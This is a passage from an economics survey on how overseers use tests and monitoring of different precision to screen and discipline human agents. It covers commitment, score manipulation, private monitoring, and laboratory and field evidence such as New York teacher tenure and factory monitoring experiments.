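Promising to blur the test is less valuable than promising leniency. Blurring the 0.9 test to an accuracy of 0.75 would bring her 0.15. Both promises make removal 62.5 percentage points more likely after a fail than after a pass, so they tempt the bad type equally. But blurring also means removing 18.75% of the agents who pass. This amounts to removing an extra 18.75% of all agents regardless of their results, which lowers her payoff by 0.1875 × 0.2 = 0.0375, the difference in value between the two promises.

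An overseer who starts out suspicious needs a harsher promise. At p = 0.6, she would remove everyone if she had no test, and doing so is worth 0.2 to her. With the 0.9 test, her best promise is to remove every agent who fails and 37.5% of those who pass. The gap between the two removal rates is still 62.5 points, and the promise is worth about 0.39. If she couldn't commit, the test would add nothing to her 0.2.

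Even with a promise, the overseer gets less than the full-information value. At p = 0.4, a perfect test is worth 0.4 × c/B to her, where c is the bad type's cost of mimicry and B is what staying is worth to it. The easier mimicry is, the more lenient she must be and the less the test is worth. If c is only a tenth of B, she gets 0.04, whereas without a promise no test would be of any use to her.

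Blackwell's result holds again in general if the overseer can make binding promises, because she can promise to treat a clearer signal like the noisier one, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Greater precision can hurt her only if she can't make that promise.

### Promising a standard

Si and Zhou's model shows how much a promise can help the overseer when agents differ by degree. The overseer wants to approve only applicants whose type is above 11. If the score is almost noiseless but she makes no promise, she gets only 0.28 per applicant out of a possible 0.80.

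If she can promise a standard of 11, she gets the full 0.80. Reaching a score of 11 takes effort of 11/θ for an applicant of type θ, which is less than the value of approval only if θ is above 11. Only the good types make the effort, so she approves exactly the applicants she wants.

Without a promise, she would relax that standard to let in applicants who narrowly missed it, and types just below 11 would then make the effort too. She is tempted here to be softer than she promised, whereas in the pass/fail test she was tempted to be harsher, but either temptation makes mimicry worthwhile.

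The promise also helps when the score is noisy. With the exponential noise used earlier, the best promised standard is worth about 0.65 at a precision of 0.5 and 0.74 at a precision of 1. Without a promise, the same scores are worth 0.43 and 0.30. Si and Zhou prove that the best promised standard deters every bad type from making an effort, along with some good types close to 11. The additional types who make an effort when precision increases are therefore all good, so the overseer's payoff always rises with precision.

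She might instead promise to use a less precise test and leave the standard open. In the numerical case, this is worth at most about 0.46, and it works only if applicants can verify the test's precision. If she chooses the test in private, she will always choose the most precise one available, because that helps her whatever the applicants have done. They expect this and prepare accordingly. For example, a university gains nothing by announcing that it is relaxed about test scores if applicants believe the admissions office still studies the exact figures.

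Competition can take the place of a promise. Suppose two applicants compete for one job that the overseer has to fill. She prefers the one with the higher score, both before and after she sees the scores, so she doesn't need to promise to choose that way. As the noise in the scores disappears, she always hires the better applicant. Si and Zhou suggest that a fixed quota of approvals could have a similar effect, because lowering the standard for one applicant would mean rejecting another.

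### Pay contracts that bind in advance

Most economic theory about motivating workers assumes that the employer can make binding promises about pay, which is why precise information usually looks so useful in it. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) describes the classic result, Bengt Holmström's 1979 *informativeness principle*. Under this principle, adding a signal that contains new information about what the worker did lowers the employer's cost of motivating him.

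In a simple case similar to the pass/fail test, a worker passes with probability q if he works and 1 − q if he doesn't. Working costs him c, and the employer can pay him a bonus but can't fine him. The smallest bonus b that makes working worthwhile satisfies b(2q − 1) = c. At q = 0.75 the bonus is 2c, and since he earns it 75% of the time, the employer pays 1.5c on average. Her average payment falls to 1.125c at q = 0.9 and to c at q = 1.

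The factor 2q − 1, which made mimicry attractive in the earlier example, makes work attractive here. The clearer signal helps the employer because the worker responds to it by working. She doesn't use the result to learn about his effort, since she already knows that he will work and that any failure is bad luck. Once the work is done, she would rather pay him nothing, but the contract obliges her to pay if he passes.

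Xia asks which of two measures is better for an employer who can sign such contracts. Suppose she wants to pay 1 on average when a project has truly succeeded and nothing on average when it has failed. With a measure that has an accuracy of 0.75, she can do this by setting a bonus of 1.5 after a pass and a fine of 0.5 after a fail. With an accuracy of 0.9, the bonus is 1.125 and the fine 0.125. If the worker can pay fines and doesn't mind risk, the less accurate measure works equally well. If she can't fine him, she can't achieve these average payments with either measure, but she can come closer with the more accurate one.

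Xia generalises this idea by comparing measures by the payments they let an employer arrange for each true outcome. If payments have no limits, a measure that allows every pattern of payments another allows can motivate at least as many kinds of action. If fines are impossible and the worker doesn't mind risk, the same comparison using only bonuses shows which measure costs the employer less. Adding a cap on bonuses gives a ranking that holds whatever the worker's attitude to risk, provided his choice of action doesn't change that attitude.

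All of these rankings are easier to satisfy than Blackwell's, so they can compare some measures that his can't, although the ranking with a cap is the same as his when the true outcome has only two possible values. An employer with a binding pay contract therefore has no reason to fear a more informative measure. The start-up's investor has no such contract, and she wants to find out who the founders are, which a worker's bonus isn't designed to reveal.

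### Giving a score less weight than it deserves

A college that wants to learn from exam scores can promise not to rely on them too heavily. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study such a promise with the students described in the last section, who differ in both natural scores and gaming ability.

The more the college relies on exam scores, the less informative they become. Let b be the weight it gives the score when deciding, for example, how large a scholarship to award. The college wants the scholarship to match the natural score as closely as possible, and it can already subtract the average inflation.

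Suppose the college keeps revising the weight b to fit the data. If S, the value of an extra unit of scholarship to a student, is 1, b settles at 0.68, where the best estimate from the data is also 0.68. But the college could do better by promising a weight of 0.59. Students would then inflate less, and the data would justify a weight of 0.74, but the college would have to keep to 0.59.

| Value of a point, S | College's rule | Weight b | Variation in natural scores that the exam could explain | Variation that the scholarships capture |
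|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revises freely | 0.68 | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | Promises a lower weight | 0.59 | 74% | 71% |
| 10 | Revises freely | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | Promises a lower weight | 0.16 | 28% | 23% |

The last column is the reduction in the college's average squared error compared with giving everyone the same scholarship. Under a promise, it is smaller than the previous column because the college deliberately leaves some of the information unused.

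Frankel and Kartik explain the gain with a small cut in the weight. Once the college stops revising, its weight is the best one for the data it has, so a slight cut does almost no harm. But the cut also reduces gaming, which immediately improves the data. With S = 1, lowering the weight by 0.01 reduces the error by about 0.0064 through better data and raises it by only 0.0004 through underusing the data.

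A college that ignored gaming would use a weight of 1, which is right for students who have no reason to inflate their scores. This weight is no better than ignoring the exam when S is 1, and far worse when S is 10.

Not everyone can make this promise. A search engine can promise to rely less on features that websites manipulate, because the websites respond mainly to its rules. One bank among many can't do the same with credit scores. If it underuses them, borrowers still manipulate their scores just as much to impress the other banks, and the bank makes worse loans than its competitors. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government, or banks acting together, might have to impose the lower weight.

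The case for the promise also depends on students differing in gaming ability and on the college caring little about that ability. If skill at preparing for exams helped students in their later courses, the college would want to know about it. If the college values that skill enough, the recommendation can reverse.

### Choosing tests without long-term promises

An overseer who can't promise how she will act later may still be able to choose how closely to monitor now. The start-up investor couldn't choose how precise the signal was, so bad founders responded to its precision by mimicking good ones. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, the overseer keeps her tests weak enough to avoid provoking mimicry.

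The overseer has an agent on probation. At any moment she can approve him, remove him or keep testing him at a cost of k a year. Approving a good type is worth +1 to her and approving a bad type −1, while removing either is worth 0. Testing produces a pass at rate g if the agent makes an effort and a fail at rate f if he doesn't. The good type always makes an effort. The bad type can do the same at a cost of c a year, but his effort is worth nothing to her.

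The agent gets +1 if she approves him and −1 if she removes him. Write V for what a bad type can expect if he stays on probation. A pass then gains him 1 − V and a fail loses him V + 1, so the information budget, the most she can test without making him mimic, is

g(1 − V) + f(V + 1) ≤ c

Beyond this limit, both types produce passes at the same rate and never produce fails, so she pays for the test and learns nothing. Within the limit, she can look for passes, fails or both.

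In Cetemen and Dilmé's example, the discount rate is 1, c is 1.6 and k is 0.25. If she looks for passes and fails at the same rate, V cancels out of the inequality and the rate can be at most 1.6/2 = 0.8. Under this *balanced test*, V is −0.8/1.8, or about −0.44, because a bad type stays idle until a fail arrives. At the same V, she could run a *pass-only test* at a rate of about 1.11 or a *fail-only test* at 2.88.

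Fail-only tests are cheap in this sense when the bad type's prospects are poor. He is likely to lose his place anyway, so a fail costs him little and doesn't give him much reason to work. When his prospects are good, a pass adds little to what he already expects, so she can look for passes more intensively. The overseer spends the whole budget on whichever kind of evidence is worth more to her, and that gives the following plan. (Solving the model's equations gives the cutoffs and rates.)

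| Belief p that the agent is bad | What the overseer does | Rate of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Approves him at once | None |
| 0.42 to 0.66 | Looks only for passes | 1.33, falling to 1.11 as p rises |
| About 0.66 | Looks for both | 0.8 each |
| 0.66 to 0.69 | Looks only for fails | 2.88, rising to 3.20 as p rises |
| Above 0.69 | Removes him at once | None |

Her belief p that the agent is bad rises while she looks for passes and sees none, and falls while she looks for fails and sees none. Either way, p reaches about 0.66 (a 0.34 probability that he is good) and stays there. She then runs the balanced test until it gives a result. At this belief, going without a result no longer changes p, because a good type is as likely to have gone without a pass as a bad type is to have gone without a fail.

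An agent who starts at p = 0.5 first faces a pass-only test. About 48% of good types pass before the belief stops moving, which takes 0.55 years if the agent does not pass. The remaining good types and all the bad types then wait another 1.25 years on average for the balanced test. In total, a good type waits about 1.05 years and a bad type 1.8. An agent who starts above 0.66 first faces fail-only tests, and there good types wait longer than bad ones.

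The overseer never makes a mistake about an agent she puts on probation, but at p = 0.5 she gets only about 0.105, compared with 0.5 if she knew his type at once. Delay and the losses from probation account for the whole difference. In this model, the bad type's response limits how fast she can test, even though no bad type ever mimics the good type, whereas in the start-up model it reduced what she could learn from a given signal.

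Her plan depends on the cost of mimicry, c. With k still at 0.25, she tests nobody if c is 1 or less, because any test weak enough to deter mimicry would take too long. If c is between 1 and 1.5, she uses pass-only tests until her belief reaches its resting point, and if c is above 1.5, she also uses fail-only tests. If probation costs 0.5 a year or more, she never starts with pass-only tests. She uses fail-only tests if c is more than four times k, and otherwise decides at once.

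Adding random errors to these tests doesn't help the overseer. An error that makes idle agents pass or working agents fail leads her to approve or remove some agents regardless of their effort, and it doesn't let her run the informative part of the test any faster. Running a test less often is a better way to weaken it. This result applies to errors she chooses to add, not to those she can't avoid.

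Cetemen and Dilmé also work out her best plan if she could commit to one for the whole probation. Depending on her initial belief, it may be to decide at once, to look for fails as intensively as she can while looking for passes at a fixed rate, or to look only for passes forever. From p = 0.5 in the example, the best plan is to look for passes at a rate of 1.6 and never remove anyone. This rate is higher than those in the table because a bad type who is sure of keeping his probation has less to gain from a pass.

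This plan is worth about 0.135 to her, compared with 0.105 without the promise. To keep the promise, she must keep paying for an agent she is almost certain is bad. If she removed such agents, bad types would have a reason to work, and she would have to slow the test. At the resting belief of 0.66, a promise would gain her nothing, because the balanced test is already as good as any plan she could promise.

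In the model, even an overseer without these long-term promises must approve an agent who passes and remove one who fails. Cetemen and Dilmé compare this to a probationary job that guarantees a permanent post after a successful assessment. The employer can choose how to assess the worker and can end the probation early, but she can't overrule the result. If the overseer could overrule the test, some of the same outcomes would remain possible, but for other costs and payoffs the players would have to randomize, as they did in the original pass/fail test.

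In other work on the choice of tests, unlike here, the overseer has wider powers of commitment and may value effort. In *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2019), she divides a limited capacity between looking for evidence that the agent worked, which she rewards, and evidence that he didn't, which she punishes. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) gives the example of a medical board that can motivate doctors either by looking for strong evidence of malpractice and withdrawing a doctor's licence when it finds some, or by collecting many weak signs that together lead to a suspension.

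### When only the overseer sees the signal

All the promises so far concern results that someone else can check. But a manager who watches her staff through software may be the only person who knows what it recorded. Zhu (2024), in *Better monitoring … Worse outcome?*, shows how extra information that only the manager sees can destroy a worker's incentives, even though the worker has no hidden type and has a contract with the firm.

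The contract can depend only on what the manager reports, so it must leave her equally well off whether she reports a pass or a fail. Otherwise she would always give the report that saved her money. Since she loses nothing by reporting a fail, the contract can include a threat to dismiss the worker, but it can't control what she counts as a fail. Zhu argues that the manager will choose the rule that makes him work hardest now, which means failing him after any result that is even slightly more likely when he shirks.

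The quality of the evidence therefore matters. Suppose working lowers the agent's payoff by c, and customers complain 1% of the time if he works and 11% of the time if he shirks. A punishment of 10c after each complaint is just enough to make him work. He is still punished 1% of the time when he works, so he loses 0.1c on average.

Now the firm installs an activity tracker that gives a bad reading 40% of the time if he works and 60% of the time if he shirks. Shirking raises the chance of a bad reading by 20 percentage points but the chance of a complaint by only 10, so the tracker has more of what Zhu calls *incentive power*, the ability to create incentives. But it has little *statistical power*, because it often gives a bad reading when he has worked. If the firm used the tracker alone, a punishment of only 5c would be enough to deter shirking, but he would suffer it 40% of the time even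 if he worked, an average loss of 2c.

When the manager has both signals, a bad reading without a complaint is more likely if the employee shirked (53%) than if he worked (40%), so she fails him after any complaint or bad reading. An employee who works now fails about 41% of the time, and one who shirks fails 64% of the time. The punishment needed to make him work falls to 4.2c, but the average punishment for an employee who works rises from 0.1c to 1.7c.

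If his work is worth 2c to the firm, it was worth arranging when complaints were the only signal, because the total cost was 1.1c. Adding the tracker raises the total cost to 2.7c, so the two sides do better with a contract that has no serious punishment and expects no effort. Both would be better off if the manager ignored the tracker, but nobody can tell whether she failed the worker because of a complaint or a bad tracker reading.

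Zhu's main example takes this to an extreme. The manager first sees only rare accidents, which become rarer as the worker tries harder. She then also gets a continuous record of his output, which moves up and down mostly by chance. Over a very short time, effort barely changes the chance of a fall in output, but it changes the chance of an accident far less, because accidents are so rare. If she checks 10,000 times a year, full effort might lower the chance of a fall between checks from 50% to 49.5%, and the chance of an accident from 0.01% to zero. She therefore fails him after every fall, about half the time. The only way to protect him is to remove the threat of dismissal, and without it he makes no effort.

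The collapse depends on how the manager chooses between reports, since she is indifferent between them. A rule that ignored the output record would also be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. Other models of private monitoring allow such rules, and in those models better information never hurts. Zhu excludes such rules, arguing that a manager who is free to choose will want more effort today. The other models might better describe a firm whose managers care about their reputation for fairness.

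Delaying the information doesn't solve the problem. In the partnership described by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, receiving results in batches reduced the losses from punishment. But when Zhu's manager opens a batch, she can no longer influence the work behind the earlier results. She would base her report only on the latest result, because only the latest effort can still respond to her rule. The worker knows this and makes no effort until the last moment. Slow decisions, which partly replaced a promise in the start-up model, fail for the same reason.

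She can do better by recording only the worker's total output at each review. If she never sees the daily changes, she can't fail him for one bad day. In Zhu's solution, reviews come at regular intervals, and the worker passes if his output since the last review reached a set standard. The best interval is a compromise, because longer intervals make a poor total stronger evidence of shirking but also make the threat of dismissal more distant when he decides how hard to work.

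## What laboratory and workplace evidence shows

An experiment could check the theory's main prediction by having some subjects play agents and others play overseers in the pass/fail test, keeping every payment the same and changing only the test's accuracy. If bad types respond as the theory predicts, then with the payoffs used earlier, raising the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.75 should increase the overseers' gain, and raising it further to 0.9 should eliminate that gain. If bad types never mimic, the gain should keep rising.

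The experimenter has to keep the stakes fixed in such a test, because higher stakes also encourage mimicry. The experimenter also has to measure the overseers' decisions as well as the mimicry, since mimicry can increase without harming an overseer. The test needs at least three levels of accuracy, because comparing 0.65 with 0.75 would show only the rise, and comparing 0.75 with 0.9 would show only the fall.

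None of the studies below does all of this, and none found that an overseer's benefit rose and then fell as her signal became clearer.

### Paying to look good in the laboratory

Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, came closest. In their experiment, 160 subjects at the University of Bonn took turns as workers and personnel managers for 40 rounds, with a new random partner each round. A worker was either suitable for a job or not, and only he knew which. He chose how much effort to put into a test. A suitable worker's preferred effort was 50 and an unsuitable worker's was 40. A worker lost x²/2 points if his effort was x units away from his preferred level, and he gained 100 points if he got the job.

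The manager earned 100 points for hiring a suitable worker or turning down an unsuitable one, and nothing for either mistake, so the two mistakes were equally bad, as in the pass/fail test. She saw the worker's effort exactly in half of the sessions and with a random error (standard deviation 5) in the other half. The share of suitable workers was two thirds in some sessions and one third in others, while the payoffs stayed the same.

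When two thirds of workers are suitable, noise should help the manager. Without noise, an unsuitable worker can exactly match a suitable worker's effort of 50. He gives up 50 points for a job worth 100, because a manager who can't tell the workers apart hires them all. With noise, suitable workers raise their effort to 54 to stand out, while unsuitable ones exert only 48, so the manager can partly tell them apart.

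When only one third are suitable, noise should hurt her. She would then hire nobody if all workers looked the same, so without noise the suitable ones raise their effort to about 54. Copying that would cost an unsuitable worker 100 points, which is all he could gain. (The noiseless game has other equilibria too, and these predictions are for the ones that survive standard ways of ruling out implausible beliefs.)

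The table uses the last 20 rounds, after most of the learning was over. The shares of correct decisions follow from the hiring rates that Jeitschko and Normann report for each type.

| Suitable workers | Noise | Predicted effort, unsuitable and suitable | Actual effort, unsuitable and suitable | Correct decisions, predicted | Correct decisions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | No | 50 and 50 | 46.9 and 51.0 | 67% | 75% |
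| Two thirds | Yes | 48 and 54 | 45.7 and 51.5 | 76% | 70% |
| One third | No | 40 and 54.1 | 44.3 and 51.6 | 100% | 72% |
| One third | Yes | 42.5 and 55 | 45.2 and 52.8 | 90% | 69% |

A manager who ignored effort altogether could have been right 67% of the time in every row, by hiring everyone or no one.

The workers responded to noise roughly as the theory predicts. When two thirds of them were suitable, the gap between the two types' efforts was 4.0 without noise and 5.8 with it, compared with predictions of 0 and 6. The increase just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. But only about half of the unsuitable workers copied an effort of 50 when managers could see it exactly. The rest were easier to spot, so managers' decisions were about five percentage points better without noise, whereas the theory predicted they would be nine points worse.

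The five points could be due to chance. Jeitschko and Normann find no significant effect of noise on hiring rates, but with only four independent groups of players in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that precision changes how agents behave, but not that it makes the overseer's decisions worse.

The mimicry may have been incomplete partly because mistakes had little effect on payoffs. Jeitschko and Normann calculate that choosing the average effort instead of the best one reduced a worker's expected payoff by at most 5.6%. Founders whose company is at stake would have more reason to find the best response.

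A second experiment, which de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) report in *Noisy signaling*, compared several levels of noise. Here the signal is pure waste, and both types would prefer to spend nothing on it. If good types are rare and the noise is low, in theory there is no equilibrium in which only good types spend. If there were one, the overseer would accept anyone whose signal was clearly above zero, so good types would spend only the small amount needed to be accepted, and bad types would then spend it too. When there is more noise, good types must spend more to stand out, which can keep bad types away. The working paper, *Noisy signaling* (2009), adds that both types sending the same signal is an equilibrium at every level of noise.

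In the laboratory, a very clear signal kept separating good types from bad ones, although the theory predicts that it would stop doing so. Subjects settled into a pattern where only good types spent on the signal, even though bad types could have gained by spending too. As noise increased, subjects tended to move towards sending the same signal, and good types who still tried to stand out spent more. De Haan and colleagues can explain the stable separation at low noise with a simple learning model, in which players form beliefs from experience, imitate others and repeat what has worked.

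In both experiments, agents took less advantage of a clear signal than theory predicts. This is encouraging for an overseer considering buying a more precise signal, but the subjects were strangers who met for one round at a time, and those in Jeitschko and Normann's experiment earned about 13 euros each. No agent had a long-term reputation to protect, so the experiments can't test Ekmekci and colleagues' predictions that learning almost stops in a long relationship and that performance spikes before an agent is removed.

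Si and Zhou cite these two experiments as the work closest to their own, and say both focus on how behaviour differs from the noiseless case. Their prediction that the overseer's payoff first rises with precision and then falls still needs to be tested.

### When a measure decides who stays

Field studies have the high stakes that laboratory experiments lack, but the precision of monitoring is rarely the only thing that changes in them. Dinerstein and Opper (2023), in *Screening with Multitasking*, study New York City teachers, who become eligible for tenure, a permanent post, after three years. Until 2009, nearly all eligible teachers received it. The city then began to consider each teacher's *value-added*, an estimate of how much the teacher raises students' test scores. The share of newly eligible teachers who received tenure fell from 97% in 2010 to 64% in 2012.

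The rule change did not affect teachers who already had tenure, and some others were partway through probation when it happened. This let Dinerstein and Opper separate its effect from changes that affected every teacher and from the normal gains of experience. Teachers on probation raised their value-added by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of student scores. Their effect on other outcomes, such as attendance, grades and test scores in later years, got worse. Once they had tenure, their value-added went back to what it would have been without the incentive.

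The result for discipline is mixed, because teachers did more of the measured work and less of the rest. For selection, Dinerstein and Opper found that the teachers who had been best before the incentive, either at raising test scores or at the other work, increased their value-added the most. In the pass/fail test, by contrast, bad types inflate their scores the most and become harder to identify.

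They estimate that this response changed the tenure decision for only 4% of teachers, but those who gained tenure because of it were much better at the unmeasured work than those who missed out. Choosing teachers on test scores alone works less well than choosing them on everything they do, and the response reduced that loss by 28%.

Their model links the two findings. If time spent on test preparation makes other work harder, teachers neglect the other work while on probation. Under the same condition, the most able teachers raise their measured results the most, which helps the city choose whom to keep. On unmeasured outcomes, the students of teachers on probation therefore lose and later students gain, and better selection takes about 3.5 years after tenure to make up for the earlier neglect. On test scores, an early gain is followed by a very small yearly loss, which would take about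 45 years to cancel the gain.

Whether the reform improved or worsened other work is less certain than the rise in value-added. Opper and Dinerstein (2017) reported in an earlier analysis of the same reform, *Does Incentivizing Value Added Make It More or Less Meaningful?*, that students' grades and attendance also improved.

The reform also does not test precision, because it gave teachers a new target and raised the stakes at the same time. The city gave more weight to a measure and granted tenure on time to far fewer teachers, mostly by extending their probation rather than dismissing them. The reform does show that a strong response to a measure need not damage selection. Whether it does depends on which agents respond most.

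A randomised pilot in the same city did change what overseers knew, by giving school principals value-added estimates for their teachers. According to Dinerstein and Opper, 112 principals received them. Jonah Rockoff and his co-authors reported in 2012 that principals revised their opinions of teachers, and did so more when the estimates were more precise. Teachers with low estimates became more likely to leave, and test scores rose slightly. Here clearer information improved selection, as Blackwell's theorem predicts for agents who don't respond. But the study examined how principals learn and didn't set out to measure whether teachers would game the estimates once they expected principals to rely on them.

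Other studies examine what happens when the stakes change but the signal does not. Cetemen and Dilmé cite research on Italian bank employees, who were absent more often after they gained protection from dismissal. Teachers on probation were absent less often when their principals had more freedom to dismiss them. In another study, a credible threat of dismissal led more low-performing teachers to leave and improved the later work of those who stayed. These findings support the assumption that agents adjust their behaviour to keep their positions, but they can't show how that adjustment depends on noise.

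### Closer observation at work

In *Money or Monitoring* (2025), Cai, Luo and Wang report an experiment with 316 workers at 79 workstations in a Chinese electric car factory. Plant staff already visited each station about 11 times a week, for around five minutes each time. At randomly chosen stations, a monitor made one extra visit a week for six weeks and filled in a form rating each worker while the workers looked on.

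The extra visits improved discipline. Team managers' monthly scores for new workers rose by 3.1 points, from an average of 81.3. Small performance bonuses rose too, while working hours didn't change. But workers at these stations were 12.5 percentage points less likely to still have their job at the end of the year. Replacing those who left cost more than the better work was worth, for a net loss of 158 yuan per worker before counting the monitors' time.

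The factory might have gained from the departures if weaker workers had been the ones to leave. Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between workers who left the monitored stations and those who left the others. This null result covers selection through quitting, but not selection by an overseer who chooses whom to remove.

The rise in scores also has more than one possible explanation. The monitors may have told workers how to improve, as Cai and colleagues suggest. The team managers who gave the scores also kept the record of visits, so they could have known which stations were getting extra visits. Monitors filled in a rating form on the extra visits but not on their usual ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more frequent visits from the effect of being rated on the spot.

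Workers may respond to being watched even when the overseer learns nothing new. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) made monitors' activity more visible to remote workers in Kenya without changing their contracts or the monitoring technology. The workers did better on parts of the task that their contracts didn't directly pay for. In the theory, the agent knows exactly how precise the signal is. Real agents have to guess, and an overseer can affect their behaviour by changing the guess.

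An older experiment, at a telephone fundraising company, measured something much closer to mimicry. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, and some reported pledges that nobody had made. The company phoned a share of the supposed donors to check. In a study published in 2002, Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor varied how much of this cheating callers could see the company catching, and tracked how much actually took place.

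Many callers cheated more when the company seemed to catch less. But a substantial share didn't respond at all, and callers' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them. This evidence supports closer monitoring as a source of discipline, because a better check exposes a fake pledge but not the start-up founder's promotion. It also suggests that some people who could gain by deceiving an overseer won't do so. In the pass/fail test, an accurate signal regained some of its value when one in four bad types couldn't mimic, and bad types who refuse to mimic would have the same effect. The experiment did not test whether the company got better at deciding whom to keep.

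In a study published in 2012, Ethan Bernstein found that closer observation reduced output at a large mobile phone factory in China. He had curtains put up around some production lines, and those lines produced as much as 10 to 15% more. Workers had found methods faster than the official procedure, but they hid these methods and followed the procedure when managers could see them.

This resembles Prat's model, in which a fund manager makes worse decisions when his client can see them and not just their results. The factory's managers still knew how many phones each line made, but could no longer see how the workers made them. So the experiment gives a reason to monitor output rather than methods, but not to measure output less precisely. Bernstein studied the productivity of whole lines, not decisions about which workers to keep, so the experiment isn't evidence about selection.

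### When the public is watching

People often cite studies of publicity in arguments about transparency, but publicity changes who is watching as well as what they can see. An official whose words become public may worry about voters, colleagues, future employers or the ruling party, and each may want something different from him.

In an experiment that Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran published in 2012, an online newspaper posted profiles of randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, with details of what they had said when questioning ministers. On average, the profiles had no detectable effect on the delegates' performance. But in provinces where more people used the internet, profiled delegates participated less in debates and were less likely to be re-elected.

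In a one-party state, the party has great influence over who can stand again, and it may dislike the critical questions that voters would welcome. The delegates' caution makes sense if the party was the overseer they worried about. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that voters lost from a clearer signal, since the profiles gave voters better information but the delegates were adapting to the party.

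In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. In 1993, members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after a five-year delay. The researchers used software to compare what members talked about before and after the change, paying special attention to newer members, who still have more of their reputation to build.

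The researchers found signs of both discipline and conformism. Newer members came better prepared and used more data, but also engaged less freely in debate. To see which effect was larger, they measured how much others later took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential after the change, which suggests that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from caution. Influence on the discussion doesn't establish whether members set better interest rates or whether the public became better at judging them.
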